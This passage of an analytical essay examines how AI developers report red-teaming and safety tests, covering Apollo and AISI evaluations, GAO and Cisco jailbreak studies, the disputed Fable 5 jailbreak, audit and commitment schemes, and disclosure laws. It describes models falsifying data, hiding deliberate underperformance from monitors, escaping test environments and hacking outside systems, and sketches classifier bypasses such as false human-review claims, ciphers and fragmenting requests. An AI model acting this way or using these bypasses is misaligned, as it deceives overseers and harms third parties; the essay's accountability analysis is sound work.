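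The other independent tester was Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage. In one of its tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra also voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 41% to 51% of runs, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo said that because of this, and because it had only three days, the low rates weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. The analyst firm Futurum, in its review *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, describes the outside tests as adding "texture rather than reassurance".

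The charge is correct. OpenAI names neither AISI nor Apollo in the main text of its announcement, and its seven-point safety overview names no outside tester. The announcement does quote praise for Astra's performance from several customers and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark. However, OpenAI also left out Apollo's finding that falsification fell from 36% to 0.17%, which would have been very good publicity. It may therefore have decided to leave out all outside safety tests, but their absence still makes the 0% look more conclusive than it is.

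Six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the limitations in the card's alignment section. It explained how the Hugging Face test related to Astra's training and added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI should have included that caveat with the 0% figure on launch day, when far more people were reading.

### "Most secure" and "most aligned"

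Google launched Gemini 3 as "our most secure model yet". The model card gives no absolute success rate for prompt injection attacks, so the claim would be true whether that rate had fallen from, say, 40% to 39% or from 40% to 1%. A buyer can't use the claim to compare Gemini with a competitor or to tell whether the improvement is worth an upgrade.

OpenAI went further and compared Astra with everyone else's models, calling it "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world" in the launch post on its forum, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*. A week later, it repeated the claim on a page for business customers, *GPT‑6 Astra*. The results table in the OpenAI announcement has six rows on alignment, and only one includes other companies' models. That row covers an internal test of safe computer use, on which Astra scored 2.4%, Fable 5.1 scored 9.5% and Opus 5 scored 11.5% (lower is better). It has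 no score for Google's model.

This is decent evidence that Astra operates a computer more safely than the Claude models in OpenAI's tests, but weak evidence about how the models behave in real use, because OpenAI chose and ran the tests. Anthropic made a similar claim in June, when it called Mythos 5 "field-leading" based on results from Petri, a public audit tool. Anthropic originally released Petri, and AISI and the nonprofit Meridian Labs used it to compare several developers' models. The two claims don't conflict, since Astra came out three months later, but OpenAI's announcement includes no Petri result, so readers can't use it to compare the two models on the same test.

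### When candour pays

OpenAI did include one piece of serious bad news in the launch announcement, which was that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. OpenAI relies on programs that read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, so the decline weakens a safeguard that it was promoting at the same time. OpenAI wrote in the fifth point of its safety overview that monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol".

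Readers have to go to the card to learn how large the problem is. Gooding reports that when OpenAI told Astra to hide that it was deliberately underperforming, OpenAI's monitors caught fewer than 11% of cases on one benchmark and none on another. In *Path to Astra*, published two days before the launch, OpenAI presented monitoring of the model's reasoning as a way to "rapidly detect and contain" misaligned actions and promised to be transparent about the remaining risks, but didn't mention that Astra was harder to monitor.

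Still, OpenAI could have reported the decline only in the card, as it did with AISI's findings. It may have publicized the decline because it took the problem seriously, or because researchers would have found it in the card anyway and accused the company of hiding it. Either way, the admission seems to have drawn little attention away from the launch. The Next Web (2026) reports that most of the attention went to the claim that Astra amounted to artificial general intelligence.

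Anthropic published the highest prompt injection rates of spring 2026 and was praised for it. This was less of a sacrifice than it looks, because Anthropic also published the much lower rates with safeguards, and the high rates without them made the safeguards look better. Google published no figures, so it couldn't make the same argument for its own defences.

Companies may therefore benefit most from candour when they have a fix to show. The self-harm regression fits this pattern, since Anthropic introduced it in its summary alongside the update that largely fixed it on claude.ai. The decline in Astra's monitorability doesn't fit, because OpenAI reported it without a fix and called it a problem for further research. Two cases are too few to confirm the pattern, but they suggest that readers should give more credit for an admission that comes without a solution.

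### Four tests of a report

Intentions are hard to see from outside, so it is more useful to ask whether a document would have looked different if the results had been worse. Four features would help separate reporting from marketing:

1. **Bad news in the summary.** Most people read nothing else, so a regression on page 97 reaches few buyers.
2. **Measures fixed in advance.** If a company announces beforehand which results it will report, it can't pick the best ones afterwards.
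3. **The same measures across releases.** Otherwise a company can drop a test when a model does badly.
4. **Publication away from launches.** A company that reports only when it has something to sell is under pressure to make the new model look better than the last.

A company could pass the first test with a trivial admission, and it sometimes has good reason to fail the third, such as when every model passes an old evaluation. A publication that passes the fourth can't replace a card on launch day, because customers need one when they decide whether to buy. But it can add later results from the same product, including problems that appeared in use.

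The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card does reasonably well on two of the four.

| Test | Result for Anthropic's June card |
|---|---|
| Bad news in the summary | Mixed: includes self-harm and reckless actions; omits the browser regression and AISI's sabotage result |
| Measures fixed in advance | Mostly fails: no public commitment on which safety regressions the summary would report |
| Same measures across releases | Mostly passes |
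| Publication away from launches | Fails: published on launch day |

On the first test, the summary is more candid than the table can show. Anthropic also admits there that Mythos 5 sometimes takes actions it knows are wrong, and that its reasoning is harder to read than that of earlier models. In September, Anthropic went a bit further in its card for the next version, stating near the front that Mythos 5.1 is "less honest under pressure" than recent Claude models. Anthropic also reported in that card that an outside tester had seen the model break out of a restricted environment to read files.

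Choosing measures in advance would have made the browser result easier to interpret. Anthropic saw that Mythos 5 did badly with the existing safeguards, built better ones, and reported that the new ones stopped every attack in the same 129 scenarios. If its engineers used those scenarios while developing the new safeguards, the perfect score is weak evidence of how they handle unfamiliar attacks. A company could avoid this doubt by setting aside some attacks for testing before it starts on the fix. Anthropic sets thresholds in advance for some dangers, such as help with biological weapons, but the card has no equivalent for prompt injection.

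The card is strongest on consistency with earlier cards. Anthropic reused the malicious coding prompts, the harmful computer tasks and the automated attacker for the computer-use test from the two previous Opus cards. It replaced some prompts about violence and updated the model that grades the coding answers, but it disclosed both changes and warned that older scores may differ from those it first published. CAISS found the card less open in one respect, because Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about test material in its training data.

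Anthropic published the card on 9 June, the day it began selling Fable 5. It revised the card twice that month. The recorded changes are mostly corrections and the update to the fourth safeguard, and they include no new test results. A customer who bought Fable 5 for browser work on 9 June could learn from page 97 that better safeguards existed, but the card gave no date for their arrival.

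## What outsiders can check

A customer who reads that no browser attack got past Anthropic's newest safeguards can try a few attacks and see whether they fail, but can't find out how many tests Anthropic ran and left out of the card. A precise claim isn't necessarily easier to check. "We found 300 flaws and fixed 270" is more precise than "our assistant resists hidden instructions", but outsiders can test only the second claim because they have no way to count the flaws.

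The invented email company could make claims of both kinds.

| Claim | Who could check it | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| The original hostile email no longer works | Any customer | The text of the email |
| Without the mail filter, the attack works in 12% of runs | A tester with special access | A version of the assistant with the filter off |
| The filter misses rewritten emails because it gives them a low risk score | A tester with special access | The filter's scores |
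| The red team found 300 flaws and engineers fixed 270 | Only the company | All the red team's records |
| The company ran ten tests and reported all ten | Only the company | A record of every test, including abandoned ones |

Outsiders, like red teamers, can refute a safety claim much more easily than they can confirm one. This is why the outside tests of 2025 and 2026 revealed many problems with the models but confirmed almost none of the developers' own figures.

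### Covert tests of four chatbots

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested chatbots with only ordinary access and without telling the developers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers tests from spring 2026 of the four most used platforms, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. With the help of experts, GAO chose one scenario involving explosives and one involving the electricity grid, and randomly assigned two platforms to each.

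At some point, all four platforms refused a request, removed information or suspended an account. GAO got past these safeguards with common techniques and obtained an attack plan from each platform in under 12 hours. It then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged all four feasible. However, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that in one case the plan had roads in the wrong place.

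These tests show that the safeguards on ordinary consumer products did not reliably stop this kind of misuse in the spring. They provide little information about failure rates, because GAO ran only one test per platform. The scenarios weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, four successes in four tests would be compatible with a true success rate of 40% at 95% confidence. Buyers can't use the results to choose a chatbot, because GAO replaced the names with letters. The names would have helped little, because GAO used different scenarios on different platforms.

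FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that GAO discussed more than 300 of its prompts with one company, whose representatives said that a third had led to benign answers, a third to refusals and a third to something less harmful than GAO had asked for. GAO could not easily have produced this breakdown itself. The three categories add up to all the prompts and include no harmful answers, yet GAO still got the plans it wanted. The fractions may be rough, or the company may have counted as benign some answers that were dangerous only in combination. Either way, safeguards that look decent when judged by individual prompts look useless when judged by whether GAO got a finished plan.

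GAO withheld its prompts and the details of the plans for safety reasons, as a developer would. Anthropic told GAO that it took the finding seriously and didn't dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request. But it said it couldn't verify GAO's findings, just as Anthropic's own readers usually can't verify what it reports. All four companies said their products had improved since the tests, and Google pointed out that GAO had used earlier models. Outsiders can't check whether the improvements would have stopped GAO, because only GAO can repeat the tests exactly. GAO could rerun them and publish only the number of platforms that still fail, which would help customers without helping attackers.

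### Fifteen models and several turns

Cisco, which sells network and AI security products, ran a test large enough to estimate how often attacks succeed. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports the results for 15 closed models, which outsiders can use but not download. Each model received 2,006 single prompts designed to get it to misbehave. Cisco also made 6,986 attacks in longer conversations, where the attacker could rephrase a refused request, adopt a persona or escalate gradually.

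| Model | Attacks that succeed with one prompt | Attacks that succeed over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look equally safe with single prompts, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often in conversation. Nova 2 Lite did far better in conversation than with single prompts, so the two tests probably measure partly different things. Turning on one setting halved Grok's failure rate, which is useful for developers building on that model to know. Conley and Chang think providers should document such effects. They also suggest that companies publish a separate rate for each attack strategy and review any model whose single-prompt and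 conversation failure rates differ by more than 15 percentage points, as they do for eight of the 15 models.

Cisco calculated its multi-turn rates per attack, and each conversation contained about 4.8 attacks on average. Opus 4.5 could therefore have failed in anywhere from about 11% of conversations, if the successful attacks were bunched together, to more than half, if each came in a different conversation. With about 97 conversations per model, the results are also less precise than the number of attacks suggests. GPT-5.4's margin of error is about four percentage points if attacks are treated as independent, but about nine if each conversation is counted once.

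Cisco tested the models without the filters and standing instructions of finished products, as Conley and Chang state explicitly. They also chose hard prompts, so the rates don't show how often ordinary users get harmful answers. They used the success labels from Cisco's evaluation system without judging the answers again.

Cisco's test therefore can't confirm a system card's figures for a product with safeguards on, or for instructions hidden in a web page. It also can't settle Google's claim that Gemini 3 has "increased resistance to prompt injections", because Google is comparing it with earlier Gemini models and Cisco tested only one. But buyers can at least learn from Conley and Chang that most attacks of a related kind succeeded when the attacker continued the conversation.

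### Tests with the developer's help

Some testers get access that customers don't have. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, OpenAI found that the Claude models were more prone to certain jailbreaks than its own. In a test for made-up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which prevented false answers but made the models much less useful. Anthropic found that some OpenAI models cooperated with requests to plan terrorist attacks or design biological weapons "with little resistance".

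A competitor is in some ways an ideal tester, because it has the skill to find flaws and no reason to hide them. It might have a reason to exaggerate them, though Anthropic and OpenAI each knew that the other was about to publish too. Both warned that the tests were artificial and might not reflect real use, and Anthropic admitted that its set-up might have disadvantaged OpenAI's models, especially in tasks with outside tools. The exchange gave readers a second opinion on how the models behaved, but neither company saw the other's red-team records, so it couldn't reveal what either had already found and left unpublished.

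Government testers had more access to Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AISI tested its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreaks. Anthropic gave the testers early versions of the filters, models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, design documents, a list of known vulnerabilities and the filters' scores. Unlike an ordinary attacker, who sees only that a prompt was blocked, a tester with the scores can tell whether a rewritten prompt came closer to getting through.

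The institutes found that falsely claiming a human had already reviewed some material could get it past the filters entirely. They also found ciphers that disguised harmful requests and ways to split a harmful text into harmless-looking fragments. One universal jailbreak was serious enough that Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards instead of patching the one exploit. The testers also built a program that refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, which Anthropic said it was still using to improve its defences.

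This is decent evidence that Anthropic's safeguards had important flaws that outsiders could find, and that it acted on several of them. But the account is Anthropic's own, and it doesn't include the number of flaws, success rates or any retests. The institutes tested several versions before and after release, so they were well placed to know whether the fixes worked, while the public has to rely on Anthropic's account.

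Results from special access can also be hard to interpret, because testers often switch safeguards off to see what the model does without them. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI gave models internet access and turned off the filters that block hacking. The models took 19 actions to try to hack third parties, including an attempt to put malicious code into an open-source project. OpenAI objected that the conditions "do not reflect ordinary use". That is true, but turning the filters off let AISI learn what would happen if they failed. Testers need results with and without safeguards to tell whether the model or its safeguards are preventing harm, and usually only the developer can provide both versions.

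Government testers don't always publish what they find. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a two-day exercise in October 2024, part of a NIST programme, in which about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break AI systems. The results were never published, reportedly for political reasons. The newer US programme for testing models before release is voluntary, and according to PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*, the administration hasn't published full details of how it will evaluate them. Customers therefore learn very little from being told that a government tested a model, unless the tester is also allowed to publish.

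### The disputed Fable 5 jailbreak

Shortly after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator announced that he had "liberated" it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, his evidence was screenshots of answers on hacking, chemistry and explosives, along with what he said were the model's internal instructions. Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems.

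Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a jailbreak. Pliny had persuaded the model to continue after it refused. Anthropic accepts that this happens with nearly all language models, but counts an attack as a true jailbreak only if it gets past the separate filters and yields meaningful help with, say, a biological weapon. Both sides could be right, because a person can talk a model out of a refusal without triggering or defeating a filter.

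The rest is about facts, and an outsider can check some of them more easily than others.

Anthropic said that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the outputs. This is plausible, because the product passes risky requests to the older Opus 4.8, and a screenshot doesn't prove which model wrote the text. Anthropic has the logs, but Pliny can see only what appears on his screen, and readers can see only his screenshots.

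Anthropic also said that the outputs that did come from Fable 5 contained only general information from public sources and gave no real help to an attacker. An independent chemist could check this by reading the full transcripts, but the answer would also depend on the standard for harm. Anthropic's standard treats public information as harmless. GAO concedes that the information in its own tests wasn't new, but considers the plans dangerous because the platforms assembled them in hours instead of weeks or months. I find GAO's standard more convincing for a finished plan and Anthropic's for a few scattered facts, and screenshots don't show which of these Pliny had.

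Anthropic said that a wider review of recent usage found no sign that anyone had got around the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. No outsider can check this. It's also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a jailbreak that gets past the filters might also get past the review if the review relies on similar filters. Anthropic didn't explain in its reply how the review worked.

Repeating the attack is a useful check only for a short time, because models and filters change. Anthropic shut Fable 5 down soon after the launch because of the US export control directive, and has since released Fable 5.1. If Pliny's prompts failed today, the model or filter might have improved, or the prompts might never have worked as he described. GAO's tests have the same problem, since GAO published them about half a year after running them.

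Terms of use are another obstacle. AI companies generally forbid users to get around safeguards without permission, because most people who try aren't doing research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argues that these terms, and the account suspensions that enforce them, discourage honest testing. It proposes that developers promise not to sue or suspend researchers who follow agreed rules. A tester who joins a company's private bounty program gets permission but may lose the right to publish.

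Developers could fix the problem of the screenshots fairly easily by attaching a digital signature to each answer, covering the text, the time and the name of the model that wrote it. Anyone with the company's public key could then confirm that a transcript was genuine. Signatures would have settled within minutes which model wrote Pliny's outputs, without Anthropic having to open its logs, but they wouldn't have shown whether the outputs were dangerous.

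### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had far better access than Pliny. In autumn 2026 it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. That isn't red teaming, but the case is a good test of how much the public learns when an outsider can see a developer's private records.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's access to Anthropic. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time workers spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

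METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, although METR wouldn't have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. Readers can't retrace most of the reasoning. The report explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and used this right on a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

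That is a respectable reason, and METR could still state its main conclusions freely. It had also secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust. But they can't judge whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly, which matters because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

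Redaction on this scale is avoidable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a statement that METR notes every redaction important to its conclusions. The two studies covered different subjects, so they don't show that Anthropic became more secretive.

METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which gave it information that outside testing could not have provided. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated 1.97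 from one of the leading indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Nothing in the public version was false, but it would still have given readers the wrong impression, since "not yet by a factor of 2" fits 1.2 as well as 1.97. The difference also had consequences. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

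A reviewer with the same access to a red team's files could similarly check phrases such as "high frequency" or "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks" against the private counts and say whether they were fair descriptions, without publishing any attacks. The reviewer would still depend on the developer to hand over all the files. Eleven weeks is long enough to study the files provided, but the reviewer might not notice in that time that others were missing.

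### Scores, audits and forms

Researchers have proposed several remedies, which address different parts of the problem.

The mildest approach is to grade companies on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored major developers out of 100. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though some of the fall may come from new criteria and the addition of companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The largest American developers scored in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but see little benefit in a high one.

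An index can put pressure on a company that publishes nothing, but it is much less useful against one that publishes selectively, because the people who compile it see only public documents. If the email company announced that it had fixed 270 of 300 flaws, the compilers could give it credit for disclosing the number but couldn't check whether the number was right.

Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors use secure access to private information to verify developers' safety and security claims. They define four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a particular system to continuous checking that should remain reliable even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. They argue that public transparency is not enough on its own, because some relevant details are legitimately confidential and require expertise to interpret.

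Auditing the email company's claim would take two checks. To test whether the 270 fixes were real, an auditor could pick 30 at random from the company's list and rerun the attacks. If all 30 attacks failed, the auditor could be 95% confident that no more than about 10% of the fixes were faulty, at least against the original attacks.

That sample wouldn't show whether the list was complete, because it couldn't include a finding that nobody had entered. To check that, the auditor would have to start from other records, such as testers' messages, outsiders' reports or bills for computing time, and see whether each finding appeared on the list. If the computing records showed 14 large test runs and the company had reported ten, the auditor could ask about the other four, which may have an innocent explanation, such as a crash halfway through. Similarly, financial auditors trace the accounts back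 to receipts, but they also trace deliveries to the accounts to look for unrecorded debts.

How useful an audit is to the public depends on what the auditor may publish. METR's terms at Anthropic are a reasonable minimum, because they prevented undisclosed redactions. For red teaming, the contract should also guarantee that the auditor can publish the totals, since totals reveal no attacks. An auditor that depends on the developer for its income has much the same conflict of interest as an in-house team. METR avoided this conflict by taking no payment.

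Standard forms cost less than audits. Evaluation Cards, proposed in June 2026, are one attempt at a common format for reporting tests. A common format would solve many of the problems with denominators, because a company would have to fill in the number of attempts, the unit and the safeguards each time. However, the forms would cover only the tests that the company publishes.

A form can at least ask. It could include questions such as these:

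- How many tests of this kind did the company run on this model and leave out?
- Why did it leave them out?
- Did it drop any test that it reported for the previous model?
- Did anyone change the scoring after seeing the results?

Outsiders couldn't verify the answers, but a false one would be a lie rather than an omission, and companies are usually much more careful to avoid lying. The questions would also reduce the doubt Dye identified, where buyers can't tell whether a company measured a bad rate or measured nothing. An answer of "three, for security reasons" would reveal that the results existed, and a blank would at least give a sceptical buyer something to ask about.

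### Committing to a test before the results

A developer can also commit to reporting a test before it knows the result. If the plan isn't secret, it can do this without special technology by publishing a list of the tests it will report. Medical researchers register trials in this way so that they can't quietly drop the ones that fail.

Red teams often can't publish the whole plan, because the attacks in it might work or because a developer could train its models on them. A cryptographic commitment gets around this by fixing the contents of a document without revealing them. The email company could make one as follows:

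1. The red team writes a file with the version it will test, every attack email, the number of attempts and the rate it will report.
2. It adds a long random number to the file.
3. It runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint.
4. It publishes the fingerprint in a place where it can't alter the entry or the date, such as a public log that someone else runs.
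5. It runs the tests and publishes the results.
6. Once the attacks are safe to release, it publishes the file with the random number. Anyone can run the file through the same function and see whether the fingerprints match.

The company publishes a fingerprint of the plan, *c* = *H*(*r*, *m*), where *m* is the plan, *r* is a random number and *H* is the hash function. The company can't swap the plan afterwards, because nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same fingerprint. Outsiders also can't recover the plan from the fingerprint.

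The random number keeps a rival from guessing a short secret. Suppose the company committed only to the number of successful runs out of 50. That number has just 51 possible values, so a rival could compute the fingerprint of each in well under a second and see which one matched. Adding a 256-bit random number would create too many combinations to try.

The company can reveal attacks one at a time if it uses a structure called a Merkle tree. It takes a separate fingerprint of each attack, each with its own random number, and keeps combining the fingerprints in pairs until one remains. If the company had committed to 400 attacks this way, it could later reveal any one of them along with about nine other fingerprints, and anyone could confirm that the attack was in the original set. An auditor could choose which attack to reveal, and the other 399 would stay private.

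This would have been useful for the browser test of Mythos 5, where readers couldn't tell whether engineers had built the new safeguards around the test scenarios. If Anthropic had committed to a private group of attacks before starting on the fix, a perfect score on that group would have been more convincing. The commitment could prove that the attacks hadn't changed but not that the engineers had never seen them, so an outside body would ideally keep the file of attacks.

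A company could still cheat by running 20 tests privately, picking the three with the best results and only then "committing" to those three. The date on the fingerprint would be genuine, but it would fall after the tests. To prevent this, a company would have to commit before the final version of the model exists, or let an outsider choose part of the test afterwards. A company could also publish 20 fingerprints for 20 different plans and open only the most flattering. Readers could guard against this by insisting on one numbered commitment per release and a deadline for opening it. Everyone could then see if a fingerprint was left unopened, whereas outsiders can't see unreported tests today.

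A commitment also doesn't ensure that the scoring is honest. The company could follow its plan exactly and still record a forwarded invoice as a harmless reply. Committing to the raw logs as soon as the test ended would reduce this risk by preventing the company from editing them before an audit, but someone would still have to read the logs to check the scoring.

GAO could use the same method for its own secret prompts. It could publish a fingerprint of them now and release the prompts once the models it tested are no longer in use. Researchers could then confirm that GAO hadn't changed them, and try them on newer models to test the companies' claims of improvement.

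## What the law requires developers to publish

Developers choose whether to commit to a test in advance, but since January 2026 California has required them to publish some information about AI safety. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules, all mainly about disasters. The three state laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property loss, in a single incident. If each stolen invoice cost a customer $20,000, the hostile email would have to work more than 50,000 times in one incident to exceed the $1 billion threshold. These laws therefore let a company keep almost everything in the hostile email's record private.

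### Who has to publish

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the duties fall on large developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The same thresholds appear in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

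The EU's AI Act has its strictest rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has this risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission still expects these rules to affect only a small number of providers. Providers can show they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025).

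If the invented email company built its assistant on someone else's model, none of the three states would count the company as a frontier developer, however badly the assistant failed. The model's developer would probably have duties, but these concern the model's catastrophic risks, not the products other companies make with it.

### Public documents and confidential reports

| Law | Public | Officials only | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
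|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework; report with each new model | Summaries of risks from the company's own use of its models; incident reports | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | Much the same | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, plus a redacted audit report from 2028 | Much the same | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and code | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks | Full framework and model reports; incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

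In California, the framework has to describe how a large developer decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it uses outside testers and how it responds to incidents. New York's wording is slightly stricter because the developer must describe "in detail" how it handles these. With each new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. It can publish all of this in a system card, so some of what a card contains is now legally required, though the prompt injection rates in Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards generally are not.

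A summary can be very short, because none of the three state laws sets a minimum level of detail for results or requires developers to report the number of attempts. A developer might argue that saying the model stayed below every threshold counts as a summary. Illinois does require the summaries to be machine-readable, which would make them easier to compare if companies included comparable figures.

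Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use are exempt from freedom of information laws in California, New York and Illinois, so the public can't get them through records requests. Officials will instead produce annual reports with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

Developers may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years. This requirement is close to what Feffer and colleagues wanted when they asked how developers justify withholding details. However, it applies only to information removed from a document, so a company that leaves a test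 out of its summary altogether doesn't have to explain the omission under this rule.

### The ten items

The state laws would require developers to publish only part of a ten-item record, even for a test of catastrophic risk, such as an attempt to get a model's help with a biological weapon.

| Item in the record | What a large developer must publish |
|---|---|
| 1. Product and version | The model's release date and intended uses |
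| 2. Safeguards in place | Its general approach |
| 3. Method | How it assesses dangerous capabilities, but not each attack |
| 4. Number of attempts | Nothing |
| 5. Success rate | A summary of results, with or without a rate |
| 6. Severity | How it defines its danger thresholds |
| 7. Effort spent | Nothing |
| 8. Fix | Its general approach |
| 9. Result of the retest | How it reviews whether mitigations are adequate, but not each result |
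| 10. What remains unfixed | Nothing specific, but it may not mislead readers about the risk |

Only the first row would apply to the hostile email. These laws could cover a prompt injection that was part of a much larger danger, because one kind of catastrophic risk is a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight. A hidden instruction that could hijack agents at thousands of companies at once might qualify. A developer that judged this to be a serious possibility would have to include it in its assessments, but the developer makes that judgement itself.

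The EU's rules come closer to covering red teaming itself. The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to carry out adversarial testing and describe it in detail in their technical documentation. The EU's Code of Practice also calls for safeguards against systemic risks that withstand pressure such as jailbreaking. But providers give the documentation to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, on request. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says the code only recommends making documentation public.

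Companies that build products on a model are also entitled to some documentation, normally within 14 days. The Act requires this documentation to cover matters such as permitted uses, licences and input formats, but not red-team results. A European regulator could therefore read about attacks on the model inside the email assistant, while the company selling the assistant could not.

### Weaknesses that nobody has exploited

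Under the state laws, a developer generally doesn't have to report a weakness that has caused no harm. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It doesn't require injury, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, so it leaves out most of what a red team would find.

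Another gap concerns flaws found after launch. Suppose that a month after a model's release, a red team finds a jailbreak that gets real help with a biological weapon, and there is no sign that anyone has used it. The developer has already published its report on the model and needn't publish another until it releases a new or substantially modified model. It would have to follow its own framework, which might commit it to act, but the state laws don't separately require it to announce the jailbreak. Under the stricter EU code, a provider has to update its report to the AI Office if a discovery seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, though customers still might not hear about it.

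Even a real break-in may fall below SB 53's reporting threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the incident behind the test that OpenAI later used to promote GPT-6 Astra. California decided that the hack didn't meet the threshold, Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks the governor should have accepted his original draft. OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

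*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends the law's basic design, in which companies choose their own safety practices, disclose the evidence and let the government verify it. But it argues that California still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website shows how long such information can take to come out. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released through parliament. On 19 June 2026, OpenAI was using an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and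 retrieved both public and non-public data.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after looking back through billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI learned of it. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office wasn't informed until nine days after the email arrived. The government was slow too, but OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay.

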